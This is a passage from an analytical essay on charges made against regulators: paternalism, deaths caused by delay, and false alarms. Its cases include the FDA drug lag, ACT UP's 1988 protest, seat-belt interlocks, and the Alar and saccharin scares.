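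The bill's first title was the Health Freedom Act. It became law in October 1994 as the U.S. Congress' *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (1994), and it changed the FDA's position in several ways:

- The FDA could no longer treat supplement ingredients as food additives, a category in which the manufacturer has to show that a substance is safe.
- In court the government now had to prove that a supplement was unsafe, and judges were to decide the matter afresh without deferring to the agency.
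- Sellers could describe a product's effects on the body without prior approval, if they had evidence and printed a notice that the FDA had not evaluated the statement.
- Congress declared the 1993 notice void.

The agency could still act against an imminent hazard and set manufacturing standards, and makers of most new ingredients had to send it safety evidence 75 days before sale. The drawbacks of the change became clearer with ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but was not able to ban it until 2004. By then it had reports linking the herb to about 150 deaths.

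### The car that would not start

Federal rules for American cars of the 1974 model year offered manufacturers a choice of safety systems, and nearly all of them fitted an ignition interlock. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. The interlock increased belt use. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 1975 that observers on the road found about 59% of drivers in interlock cars wearing a belt, compared with about 28% in cars a year older that had only a buzzer and a light.

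Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. By the spring of 1974 someone was marketing a device to defeat the system. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, Schneider (1974), a government lawyer, explained the law on such devices to a congressman whose constituent had been offered one.

That October Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or accepting it as a way to meet the standard, and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. A summary of the bill in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library shows that Congress also gave itself 60 days to reject any future air-bag rule, so irritation with the interlock weakened the regulator's power over air bags too. President Ford signed the bill, noting in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before.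 Under the current *49 U.S.C. § 30124* of the U.S. Code (2024), regulators still may not require an interlock, but since 2012 they may let a carmaker use one to comply.

Ten years after the interlock failed, New York became the first state to fine people for not wearing a belt, and almost every other state followed. These laws restrict the same choice as the interlock, for the same reason, but elected legislatures passed them, and an unbelted driver could still start the car. Carmakers also lobbied for them, because a 1984 federal rule would have spared them from fitting air bags or automatic belts if enough states passed belt laws. It is therefore hard to tell how much the laws succeeded because their method was gentler and how much because they had no rich opponent.

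### Conkers and hanging baskets

Critics can accuse a regulator of paternalism over rules it never made. In 2004 British newspapers reported that a school in Cumbria had made children wear goggles to play conkers, a game in which players swing horse chestnuts on strings at each other's. Others reported that councils had banned hanging baskets of flowers in case one fell on a passer-by. Paul Almond's *The Dangers of Hanging Baskets* (2009) examines both stories. A teacher at the school had introduced the goggles himself as a publicity stunt, and none of the councils in the basket stories had removed a basket after assessing the risk.

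Almond compares such stories to urban legends. They set an ordinary person against a faceless bureaucracy, usually over some old custom, and they are vague enough to survive correction, because a teller can move to another example when one is disproved. He argues that they make a regulator's rules look silly and make people doubt its right to issue rules at all. That matters to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which relies on employers' cooperation and prosecutes as a last resort. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission above it, worried in 2005 that employers who believed the stories about conkers would stop listening to advice about ladders and tractors.

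The HSE launched a policy of "sensible risk management", wrote to newspapers and put a "myth of the month" on its website. The professional body for safety officers sponsored the World Conker Championships in 2007. In 2012 the HSE set up a panel that took complaints from anyone about petty decisions made in the name of health and safety, and said whether the law required them. This seems a better answer than a general denial, since the panel dealt with one decision at a time and often showed that an insurer or a nervous manager was responsible. The panel didn't change the political mood. In January 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, had promised to kill off the health and safety culture "for good", and his government was already cutting the HSE's grant by about a third. It was cutting most public spending, so the myths may have had little to do with the HSE's cut.

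### The case against paternalism

Cola companies have an obvious interest in talking about freedom, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is right. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not enough. Mill had no objection to warnings. He thought an official could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man already knows the danger, Mill thought he should be free to decide whether to cross.

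One argument for this position is that officials cannot know whether a rule does more good than harm. Suppose a limit on large drinks affects 100 customers. Twenty drink more than they would like to, and each gains 5 points of well-being from the rule. The other eighty enjoy a large drink now and then, and each loses 1 point. The rule does good overall, with 100 points gained and 80 lost. If each of the eighty loses 1.5 points instead, the total loss is 120 points and the rule does harm. A health department can count cases of diabetes, but it cannot measure whether each of these customers loses 1 point or 1.5. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make this argument in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They accept that people make mistakes, but argue that officials would need to know how large each person's mistakes are and how far that person already corrects for them, and that officials make mistakes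 too.

A second argument holds even if the officials have the numbers right. In a 2000 essay on paternalism and contract law, Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's on a matter that is properly the other's to control. A friend who throws away your cigarettes may be right about your lungs, but she has still treated you as someone who can't run your own life, and more evidence about lungs doesn't change that.

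Supporters often reply that unhealthy habits cost everyone money through taxes and insurance, but that argument would justify supervising almost anything. In a country with shared health care, skiing, having a child at 40 and eating a second helping of cheese also cost other people money. The advertisement's question about pizza slices was unfair, but it's reasonable to ask regulators where the principle stops. The people who write these rules also tend to be richer than those who lose a pleasure because of them.

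In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly answers the charge by arguing that people are predictably bad at pursuing their own goals, so a state that stops them from smoking helps them get what they want, a long and healthy life. The Centre for Health and the Public Interest adds that some freedoms matter more than others, and that buying cigarettes in a branded packet matters far less than freedom of belief. Conly's argument is strongest for smoking, because most smokers start young and many want to stop, but it is much weaker for soft drinks. In the Marist Poll, 51% of the New Yorkers who wanted to lose weight thought the city's limit on soft drink sizes was a bad idea, even though it was meant to serve their goal.

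### Smoke-free laws

Restrictions on smoking faced the same charge until the debate turned to the harm smoke does to non-smokers. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the American tobacco industry's trade body that what a smoker does to himself may be his own business, but what he does to the non-smoker is a different matter. Roper called the issue the most dangerous development the industry had faced. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and the industry spent years trying to cast doubt on that finding.

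A smoking rule that protects bystanders still restricts smokers, but not for their own good, so the second half of the paternalism charge no longer applies. Campaigners increasingly talked about workers, because a barman who needs his wages can't avoid a smoky bar as a customer can. In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in pubs, restaurants and other workplaces, and ministers presented the ban as protection for staff.

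Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers before and after Ireland's smoke-free law took effect. Among these smokers, whom the law restricted, support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and 83% afterward called the law a good or very good thing. Some may have come to accept a rule they couldn't change, but the pubs also stayed open and smokers could still smoke outside, so experience probably disproved some of their fears.

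Smoking bans protect other people from harm, but that didn't settle who had the authority to impose them. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down a state health council's ban on smoking in many indoor public places because legislators had considered such rules and not adopted them. The state legislature then passed its own law. In 2002 Bloomberg took his ban on smoking in bars to the City Council, which approved it, and the ban survived. Ten years later he took the drinks limit to the Board of Health instead, and the court struck it down, using the 1987 decision as precedent.

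The argument that smoking bans protect bystanders is also weaker outdoors, where smoke disperses. James Colgrove, Ronald Bayer and Kathleen Bachynski argued in *Nowhere Left to Hide?* (2011) that there is little evidence that smoking in parks and on beaches harms others, and that the real purpose of outdoor bans is to make smoking less acceptable. If they are right, the paternalism charge applies again, and officials who keep citing harm to bystanders risk their reputation for honesty.

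### Testing the charge and the replies

Few experiments isolate the words "nanny state", so most of the evidence concerns the arguments behind them. Colleen Barry, Jeff Niederdeppe and Sarah Gollust (2013) asked Americans about taxes on sugary drinks. About 54% agreed that such a tax was an unacceptable intrusion into people's lives, 58% that it was a quick way for politicians to fill holes in a budget, and 60% that it was arbitrary because it left other unhealthy foods alone. Slightly more people agreed that the tax was arbitrary than that it was intrusive, which fits the trouble New York had over its exemptions.

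Supporters' own wording can provoke the charge of paternalism. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) gave students messages about flossing or drinking less alcohol, in either forceful or milder language. Students who felt that a message threatened their freedom grew angry and mentally argued back, which made the advice less persuasive. But softer language also has a drawback. In *Obesity and Lifestyle Drift*, Karreman, Essman and colleagues (2025) studied 177 English newspaper articles about putting calorie counts on menus, a measure that leaves every choice open. Much of the coverage treated obesity as a matter of personal responsibility. A government that presents its policy as help for individual choices may find it harder to argue later for rules on what companies sell.

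Maree Scully and colleagues (2017), in *Competing with big business*, tested whether a policy's supporters can prepare an audience for industry arguments. They randomly assigned 6,000 Australian adults to read about a tax on sugary drinks or alcohol, or about a ban on sports sponsorship by the companies that sell them. A control group read only about the health problem. The other groups read arguments for the policy. Some of these groups also read a warning that industry would attack the policy, along with a rebuttal of its likely claims. Some read a short personal story about someone with the illness, and some read both the warning and the story. About two weeks later, 3,285 of the participants read a message against the policy from an industry representative.

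At first, only the arguments with a personal story raised support above the control group's. After the industry message, support held up better among people who had read either the warning or the story than in the control group. Neither the plain arguments nor the warning and story combined gave clear protection, and the second result is odd if the warning and the story each work alone. Nearly half the participants had also dropped out by then. Forewarning still looks worth trying, particularly where a regulator can guess what the advertisements will say.

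## The charge that delay costs lives

Regulators accused of paternalism can sometimes point to a bystander whom a rule protects, such as the barman in a smoky pub. With the cost-of-delay charge, the rule's opponents point to victims, and when the rule delays a medicine, some of those victims may die. Critics of slowing AI make the same argument when they say it would delay cures, but the charge has its longest history in American drug regulation.

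### Why the victims are hard to see

Suppose a man in Ohio dies of a heart attack in 1970, while a drug that might have saved him is on sale in London. His death certificate lists heart disease as the cause. To blame the FDA, his family would have to know that the drug existed, believe it would have worked for him, and know that an official decision had kept it out of Ohio's pharmacies. When an approved drug poisons someone, the family can much more easily trace the harm to the company that sold it and the agency that allowed the sale.

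Once people do connect a delay to deaths, the accusation is grave, because the agency has forbidden a willing company to sell to a willing patient. Critics can compare this to blocking an ambulance, which is worse than failing to call one.

In *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, a 1977 study of how Washington argued about drugs, Seidman thinks politics makes the imbalance worse. A congressional hearing needs press coverage, and injured patients and grieving families attract it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said hearings criticising an approval had been too frequent to count, but the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Officials who notice this learn that waiting is safer for them. Seidman compares this to the way people will spend almost any sum to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on making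 mines safer.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

From 1938, American companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it unless the agency objected within sixty days. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Companies then had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, get permission before testing it on people, and wait for the agency's approval, however long that took. One manufacturer, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

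New drugs then became scarcer. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted 233 new chemical entities (compounds never before sold in the United States) in the five years to 1961 and 76 in the five years to 1971.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out how much of the decline the law had caused. From data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs had responded to growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors, then used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules. The actual number was about half the prediction, and he attributed the whole gap to the 1962 law.

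He also asked whether the law had at least saved people from useless drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug should fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million through a smaller flow of drugs and information, and about $50 million more through weaker competition.

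These sums measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the same $300 million to $400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death, which is a much more alarming claim and not quite what he had calculated.

The main objection to Peltzman's method is that the gap he measured includes the effects of everything else that changed around 1962. Thalidomide had made doctors warier of prescribing new drugs and companies warier of launching them. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and safety testing was becoming more elaborate anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that the number of adventurous drugs would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

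Grabowski and his co-authors dealt with this by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific and commercial changes but much lighter rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen threefold without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. In their fuller statistical models, regulation also roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, which was more than a third of the total increase. They regard this as a low estimate, because British companies selling in America had to meet American rules too. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, as Peltzman argued, but he was probably wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

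The FDA objected instead that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years and that only minor ones had declined. Peltzman replied that the agency's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a drop. Grabowski and colleagues agreed with him because most lists by academic experts also showed a drop. An FDA witness added that he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman answered that the agency could have left money out and compared deaths and injuries from drugs with those from delay.

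Senator Gaylord Nelson, who held the hearings in 1973, pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument also concerned drugs nobody had developed. Nelson told him that in that case his study was useless.

### Wardell and the drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, identified drugs that had reached the United States later than other countries and measured the delay, which critics were already calling the "drug lag." In *Regulation and Drug Development*, a 1975 book that updates his studies, Wardell and Lasagna tracked 180 new drugs in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. By the end of that period, 82 were on sale in both countries. Of these, 43 had reached Britain first, by an average of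 2.8 years, and 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. Another 77 were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

To find out whether the extra medicines were useful, Wardell reviewed the medical evidence for most of them and asked British specialists what they prescribed. Asthma specialists estimated that nearly half their patients would have worse control of their breathing without two of the newer drugs. He also asked doctors in Rochester about twelve drugs that were not available to them. The average doctor had heard of 1.6 of them, so American patients had little chance of learning about the missing drugs and protesting.

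His most striking example was the sleeping pill. Britain had approved a safer type five years before the United States did, and Wardell and Lasagna calculated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills over five years. In New Zealand the safer type had taken about a third of the market, so they judged that earlier approval and strong official backing might have prevented a third of the deaths, or roughly 1,200. They wrote that such deaths had "so far gone unremarked". The estimate assumes that the people at risk would have switched as readily as everyone else, and it leaves out the dependence that doctors later found the newer pills could cause. Econlib, an online encyclopedia of economics, inflates the estimate by saying that more than 3,700 Americans may have died, without mentioning the one-third.

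Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution, because in Britain new drugs had added little to the harm that older ones were already doing. They had to explain a wave of British asthma deaths in the 1960s, which doctors linked to overuse of inhalers. They argued that the inhalers were not new drugs, and that better monitoring after sale would have caught the problem but testing before sale could not have. Monitoring was central to their case, but it had limits. Practolol, one of the two heart drugs Peltzman had mentioned to Nelson, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, several years after launch.

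The FDA still had to back away from its claim, made to the Senate in 1973, that Americans were not missing any valuable drug. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of its drugs bureau, said he would modify that statement and admitted that some foreign drugs offered real gains. The Cato Institute's 1979 article *Rx* reports that the agency approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973. FDA staff told Seidman that for part of that period one reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block heart medicines on his own.

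Seidman thinks Wardell got further than Peltzman because Wardell argued about effectiveness and side effects, which the FDA based its decisions on. One senior official called economic analysis "kind of ridiculous" but thought Wardell's work important. The agency reorganised its review of heart drugs, and associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused it of giving in to industry. A later inquiry found that managers had used improper methods to sideline sceptical reviewers, though it did not find that drug companies controlled the agency.

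The lag continued for another decade. *The drug lag* (1989) found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs and the United States 41.

### The protest of October 1988

By the autumn of 1988 about 45,000 Americans had died of AIDS, and patients lived about three years on average after diagnosis. The FDA had approved one drug against the disease, AZT, which many patients couldn't tolerate. Free-market critics had already taken up the patients' case in April, when the Heritage Foundation's *Red Tape for the Dying* cited Peltzman's finding that drug innovation had fallen by more than half to argue that the agency was damaging the nation's health.

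People with AIDS, unlike the man in Ohio, could also speak for themselves. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and many knew each other, ran their own newspapers and libraries, and brought medicines home from abroad in their luggage. On 11 October 1988, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), founded in New York the year before, led a demonstration at FDA headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) puts the crowd at more than 1,000, and the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts it at about 1,500.

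Some protesters lay down with cardboard tombstones at their heads. One epitaph read "Killed by FDA" and another "I got the placebo". The David Wojnarowicz Foundation's *ACT UP Holds Up FDA* records a third, for a person of color who had been "exempt from drug trials". The protest presented the harm of delay as the deaths of particular people and blamed the agency for them.

The organisers had prepared carefully. They sent out press kits in advance, and protesters held up the names of their home states so that reporters could find somebody local to interview. A handbook of more than forty pages explained drug approval to the marchers. Their demands were specific:

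- The FDA should shorten approval once a company had shown that a drug was safe and might work.
- Researchers should stop giving placebos to people with AIDS, and test new drugs against existing or other experimental ones.
- Trials should admit a wider range of patients.
- Insurers should have to pay for experimental treatment.

ACT UP said it did not want drugs released without evidence of safety or effectiveness, only released sooner. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported at the time that the activists also argued the FDA could meet many of their demands under existing law. They were attacking how the agency used its power, and most were not asking Congress to take it away. The conservative commentator Pat Buchanan debated one of the protesters on television that day and agreed with him, but for a reason closer to the paternalism charge. Buchanan said "it's their life" if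 a man with AIDS wanted to take a drug.

### Faster approval and what followed

Eight days later the FDA announced new procedures for AIDS and other life-threatening diseases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, the agency could now cut the usual three to seven years by a third to a half and let a promising drug skip the last phase of testing. A draft in the Reagan Library's *The President's 10-Point Action Plan* shows that the FDA had sent the proposal to the White House budget office on 6 September, before the protest, after work with a deregulation task force. WETA's account of the procedures as a response to the protest is therefore misleading. The protest may have sped up the announcement, and it certainly made the subject harder to drop.

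The parallel track, a form of expanded access, then let doctors give experimental AIDS drugs to people who could not join a trial. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a rise in immune cells, if it later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Also in 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. That law was mostly a bargain between the agency, Congress and the industry. In *New Rules for New Drugs*, Edgar and Rothman (1990) had already described a system moving from minimising risk towards maximising innovation.

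FDA approval times rose and then fell. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the agency took about 7 months to decide on an application in 1962 and about 27 months after 1967. The median for ordinary new drugs was still around two years in 1993, but by 1998 it was a little over one year, with about six months for urgent drugs. By 2014 the agency was reviewing most drugs in 10 months, according to *Former AIDS Activist Pushes for Stronger FDA*, an article by the law firm Rizk Law. The American lag behind Europe also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that American regulators had been first to approve about 64% of the new drugs approved in both places in the previous decade.

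The evidence on safety is less clear. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons about 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before user fees and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Each figure is based on fewer than ten withdrawals, so the difference could easily be chance. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline, which suggests that rushing to meet a deadline does some harm. FDA staff disputed the result using the agency's own data. Faster review does not seem to have caused a large rise in dangerous drugs, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest one.

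Some activists had second thoughts much earlier. About two years after the fast track began, Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that the FDA had approved two more AIDS drugs on limited evidence, that both could cause severe side effects, and that the studies meant to confirm their benefits were late. Nobody knew whether the drugs were worth taking. "We were naive," said Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group, an AIDS organisation in New York. His group now proposed a trial of the next family of drugs, the protease inhibitors, in 18,000 people over two to five years, half of whom would get a placebo.

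Delaying approval of the first HIV protease inhibitors for a longer trial would have been a mistake. A trial of one of them in about 1,100 people with advanced AIDS showed within months that it reduced deaths. The FDA approved the first three by March 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by about a quarter that year and by almost half the next. But a short trial was enough because those drugs had an unusually large effect on people at unusually high risk. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA did not get it off the market until 2023.

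### A break-even calculation

A simplified case illustrates the dispute. Suppose a company has a new heart drug that will save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound. If it has a hidden fault, it will cause 5,000 deaths in its first year on sale, after which doctors will notice and the company will withdraw it. One more year of testing would reveal whether it has the fault. Let *p* be the chance that it does.

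The threshold for precaution, *B* / (*B* + *H*), applies here with lives in place of money. *B* is the 1,000 lives lost during a year's wait if the drug is sound, and *H* is the 5,000 deaths the wait prevents if the drug is faulty. Waiting is better only if *p*, the probability that the drug is faulty, is more than 1,000 / 6,000, or one in six.

If *p* is one in ten, selling now prevents 900 deaths on average and causes 500, so waiting results in 400 more deaths. Approval carries a 10% chance of 5,000 deaths that everyone will trace to the agency, while waiting carries a 90% chance of 1,000 deaths that doctors will attribute to heart disease. But if only traceable deaths count against the official who decides, the 1,000 drops out of the formula, the threshold falls to zero, and waiting looks right however small the risk.

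Opponents in the drug debate disputed nearly every number in this calculation, and each change moves the threshold.

| Change to the example | Who argued along these lines | Waiting is better if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17% |
| Older drugs would save 600 of the 1,000 anyway | The FDA in 1973 | 7% |
| Good monitoring stops sales after 1,000 deaths | Wardell and Lasagna | 50% |
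| The wait lasts 20 months instead of 12 | Critics of slow reviews | 25% |
| The extra testing finds only half of all faults | Wardell and Lasagna, on rare side effects | 29% |

They also disagreed about *p*. Companies later withdraw only about 3% of approved drugs for safety reasons, which is far below one in six and seems to favour speed. But those drugs had already passed their tests, so the 3% figure can't be used to argue for skipping trials. Grabowski and colleagues report that by the 1970s fewer than one in ten compounds that entered clinical trials became products, though many of the rest were useless or unprofitable rather than deadly.

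The example also treats all patients alike. Someone with three years to live loses a third of that time by waiting a year, and has less to lose from a dangerous drug than a healthy person with insomnia does. This is a good reason for letting dying patients take greater risks, and AIDS activists were right to insist on it. But if everyone can get a drug outside a trial, fewer people will join the trial, and the year may pass without anyone learning whether the drug works. Activists split over this, because a rule that is best for each patient now can leave later patients not knowing which treatments work.

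### Conceding part of the charge

The charge is strongest when a delay produces no new information. If the drugs are good, people die when an application sits on a desk for twenty months or a reviewer blocks every heart drug on principle. The charge is also strong when patients have no other treatment and doctors abroad have used the drug for years. It is much weaker against a trial that will settle whether a drug works, particularly if a decent alternative exists. User fees mainly dealt with delays that produced no information. Accelerated approval shortened the delay for trials, where most of the trouble with missing evidence has arisen.

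In 1973 the FDA denied that Americans were losing anything, but within two years it had to take that back. After 1988 it accepted that waiting could kill and changed its procedures for the sickest patients, but it kept the central 1962 rule that companies must prove a drug works. The concession also divided critics who wanted the FDA to move faster from those who wanted to weaken it. Reason's *Uneasy Access* (1992) complained that many AIDS activists were content to keep winning concessions from the agency, while a smaller group backed a bill to make it approve drugs on less evidence. By the time the fast track ran into trouble, some of the people who had accused the FDA of murder were asking it to be stricter, and Cox said that "there are standards for a reason."

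No one can know whether the 1962 rule would have survived without the concessions. The activists' own experience of badly tested drugs probably did as much to change their minds as anything the agency did, but they had that experience inside a system that had agreed to include them. Grossman (2015), in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, finds that patients have far more influence at the agency than they had four decades earlier, although how much they change its decisions remains unclear.

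## The charge of false alarm

The AIDS activists who marched on the FDA agreed with its officials that the disease killed people, but disagreed with them about how much harm the agency's caution did. Critics who call a warning a false alarm go further, claiming there was never much to be cautious about. An audience that accepts this has no need to weigh a rule's benefits against its harms, because a rule against an imaginary danger can only do harm.

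### Why a warning that works looks like a mistake

Suppose a government takes a food dye off the market because there is a 30% chance that it causes cancer. Twenty years later, nobody has got cancer from it. This would be true whether the dye was harmless or the ban had prevented the harm, so the clean record is not evidence either way and the probability is still 30%. If the dye had stayed on sale for those twenty years and researchers with an 80% chance of detecting any harm had found none, the probability that it was dangerous would have fallen to about 8%, but the public would have been exposed to the risk.

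The costs of the ban are much easier to see than the harm it prevented, because a factory closed and people lost their jobs. When people see no victims to weigh against those costs, they attribute the ban to its supporters' state of mind and readily call it "panic" or "hysteria". The people whom a restriction saved are hard to identify, as were the people whom delay killed in the drug debate.

People who warn of a danger tend to get credit only when someone else ignored it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withheld approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better safety data, and the company that hoped to sell it complained to her superiors. After the drug was found to have caused birth defects in Europe, President Kennedy gave her a medal. Without those cases, she might have been remembered as an obstructive official. Comparisons can also count against a warning. Before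 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, though they could use fixes that others had paid for.

### Alar on apples

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit on the branch longer and improve its colour. It breaks down into UDMH, especially when processors heat apples for juice or sauce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which licenses pesticides in the United States, opened a special review in 1984 because both chemicals had caused tumours in animals, according to its *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993). The agency proposed a ban and then backed away from it on the advice of a scientific committee. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that seven of the committee's eight members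 were paid consultants to the chemical industry. The main baby-food companies stopped using treated apples anyway.

On 1 February 1989 the EPA said it would start taking Alar off the market, but gave growers another 18 months to use it. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III* reports that the agency estimated the cancer risk from lifetime exposure at 45 in a million, although it regards one in a million as negligible.

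Later that month the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published *Intolerable Risk*, a study of pesticides in children's food. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broke the story on 26 February to about 40 million viewers. Ed Bradley, in front of a giant apple marked with a skull and crossbones, called Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". Viewers also heard that about one preschool child in 4,000 would eventually develop cancer from eight pesticides, and that NRDC considered Alar the worst of them.

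One in 4,000 is 250 additional cancers per million people, when roughly 400,000 of every million Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. From the same estimate, a campaigner could therefore say that pesticides would give thousands of children cancer, and an apple grower could say that they added almost nothing to any one child's risk.

Many parents seem to have understood instead that the apple in a child's lunchbox might be poisonous that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994) describes parents chasing school buses to retrieve apples, and school boards in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago removing them from school menus. Lynn Goldman, a paediatrician who reviewed NRDC's study, had declined to sign off on it partly because she expected this confusion. ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare* (2010) quotes her as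 agreeing that Alar probably broke down into a carcinogen, but calling the campaign "more alarmist than it needed to be".

By June the price of a 42-pound box of Red Delicious apples had dropped from $15.46 to $8.29. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1992), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Washington put the losses of growers and others who depended on the crop at perhaps $75 million. Other estimates for the industry exceeded $100 million. Sales recovered within about two years, but by then some families had lost their orchards.

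Uniroyal, the manufacturer, stopped selling Alar for food crops that June and cancelled its registration in November. By then the EPA had proposed a ban. Its *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) cites interim results from a study in which UDMH gave mice tumours. In 1992 the agency concluded that eating treated food had posed an unreasonable cancer risk. British advisers, however, thought the risk minuscule, and C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, said that treated apples had never endangered anyone.

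Much of this disagreement came from the way toxicologists test chemicals. If the everyday dose of a chemical gives cancer to one mouse in 4,000, a laboratory testing 50 mice at a time would have to run the experiment 80 times to expect a single tumour. Researchers therefore give very large doses and scale the result down. In one set of Alar studies, the doses were so large that the mice died at half their normal age. The Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder* reports that EPA auditors agreed the dose was too high but thought the agency had probably still underestimated the danger. Later EPA work, however, found Alar only a twentieth as potent as NRDC had estimated. If most of NRDC's 250 in a million came from Alar, the corrected figure would be above 12 in a million. That is still more than the EPA's one in a million, but it would have made the broadcast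 much less dramatic.

Eleven Washington growers sued CBS and NRDC in 1990 on behalf of about 4,700. To win, they had to prove that statements in the broadcast were false, and they offered evidence that nobody had studied whether Alar caused cancer in people. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), the Ninth Circuit ruled that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess human risk and that the growers had not challenged the tests themselves. It also refused to let a jury consider the broadcast's overall message, because broadcasters could never predict what message a jury might find. The ruling did not vindicate the broadcast as a whole, since it decided only that the growers had failed to prove particular statements false and did not assess the message of images such as the skull on the apple.

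Negin, in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996), looked at about eighty articles from the previous year and a half that commented on whether Alar had been dangerous, and found that all but a handful treated the affair as a false alarm. Some repeated a claim the EPA had called nonsense, that a child would have to eat hundreds of apples a day to be at risk. Negin blamed a public relations campaign by the food industry, which was lobbying for laws against disparaging farm produce. At least twelve states had passed such laws. Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, called the affair a hoax in a letter to the magazine that published the article, and Negin answered that Uniroyal was one of the donors to Whelan's organisation.

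Industry lobbying is only part of the explanation. Reporters who had covered the panic were embarrassed by it, and an economist at a Washington think tank told the Los Angeles Times that journalists now called him to ask whether a new risk was serious "or is this another Alar?" The public's panic was far out of proportion to the risk, but the risk was real, and the EPA had announced before the broadcast that it planned to remove it.

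### Saccharin

The artificial sweetener saccharin was a better example for people who wanted to cite a baseless scare. In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it from food after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet containing 5% saccharin. The agency had little choice, because the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of American food law, forbade any additive that caused cancer in animals, regardless of the dose or the product's usefulness.

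Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had already banned cyclamate. Many dieters and people with diabetes wrote to Congress, and the makers of diet products ran advertisements pointing out that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. In November Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, paid for more research and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. It then kept renewing the suspension.

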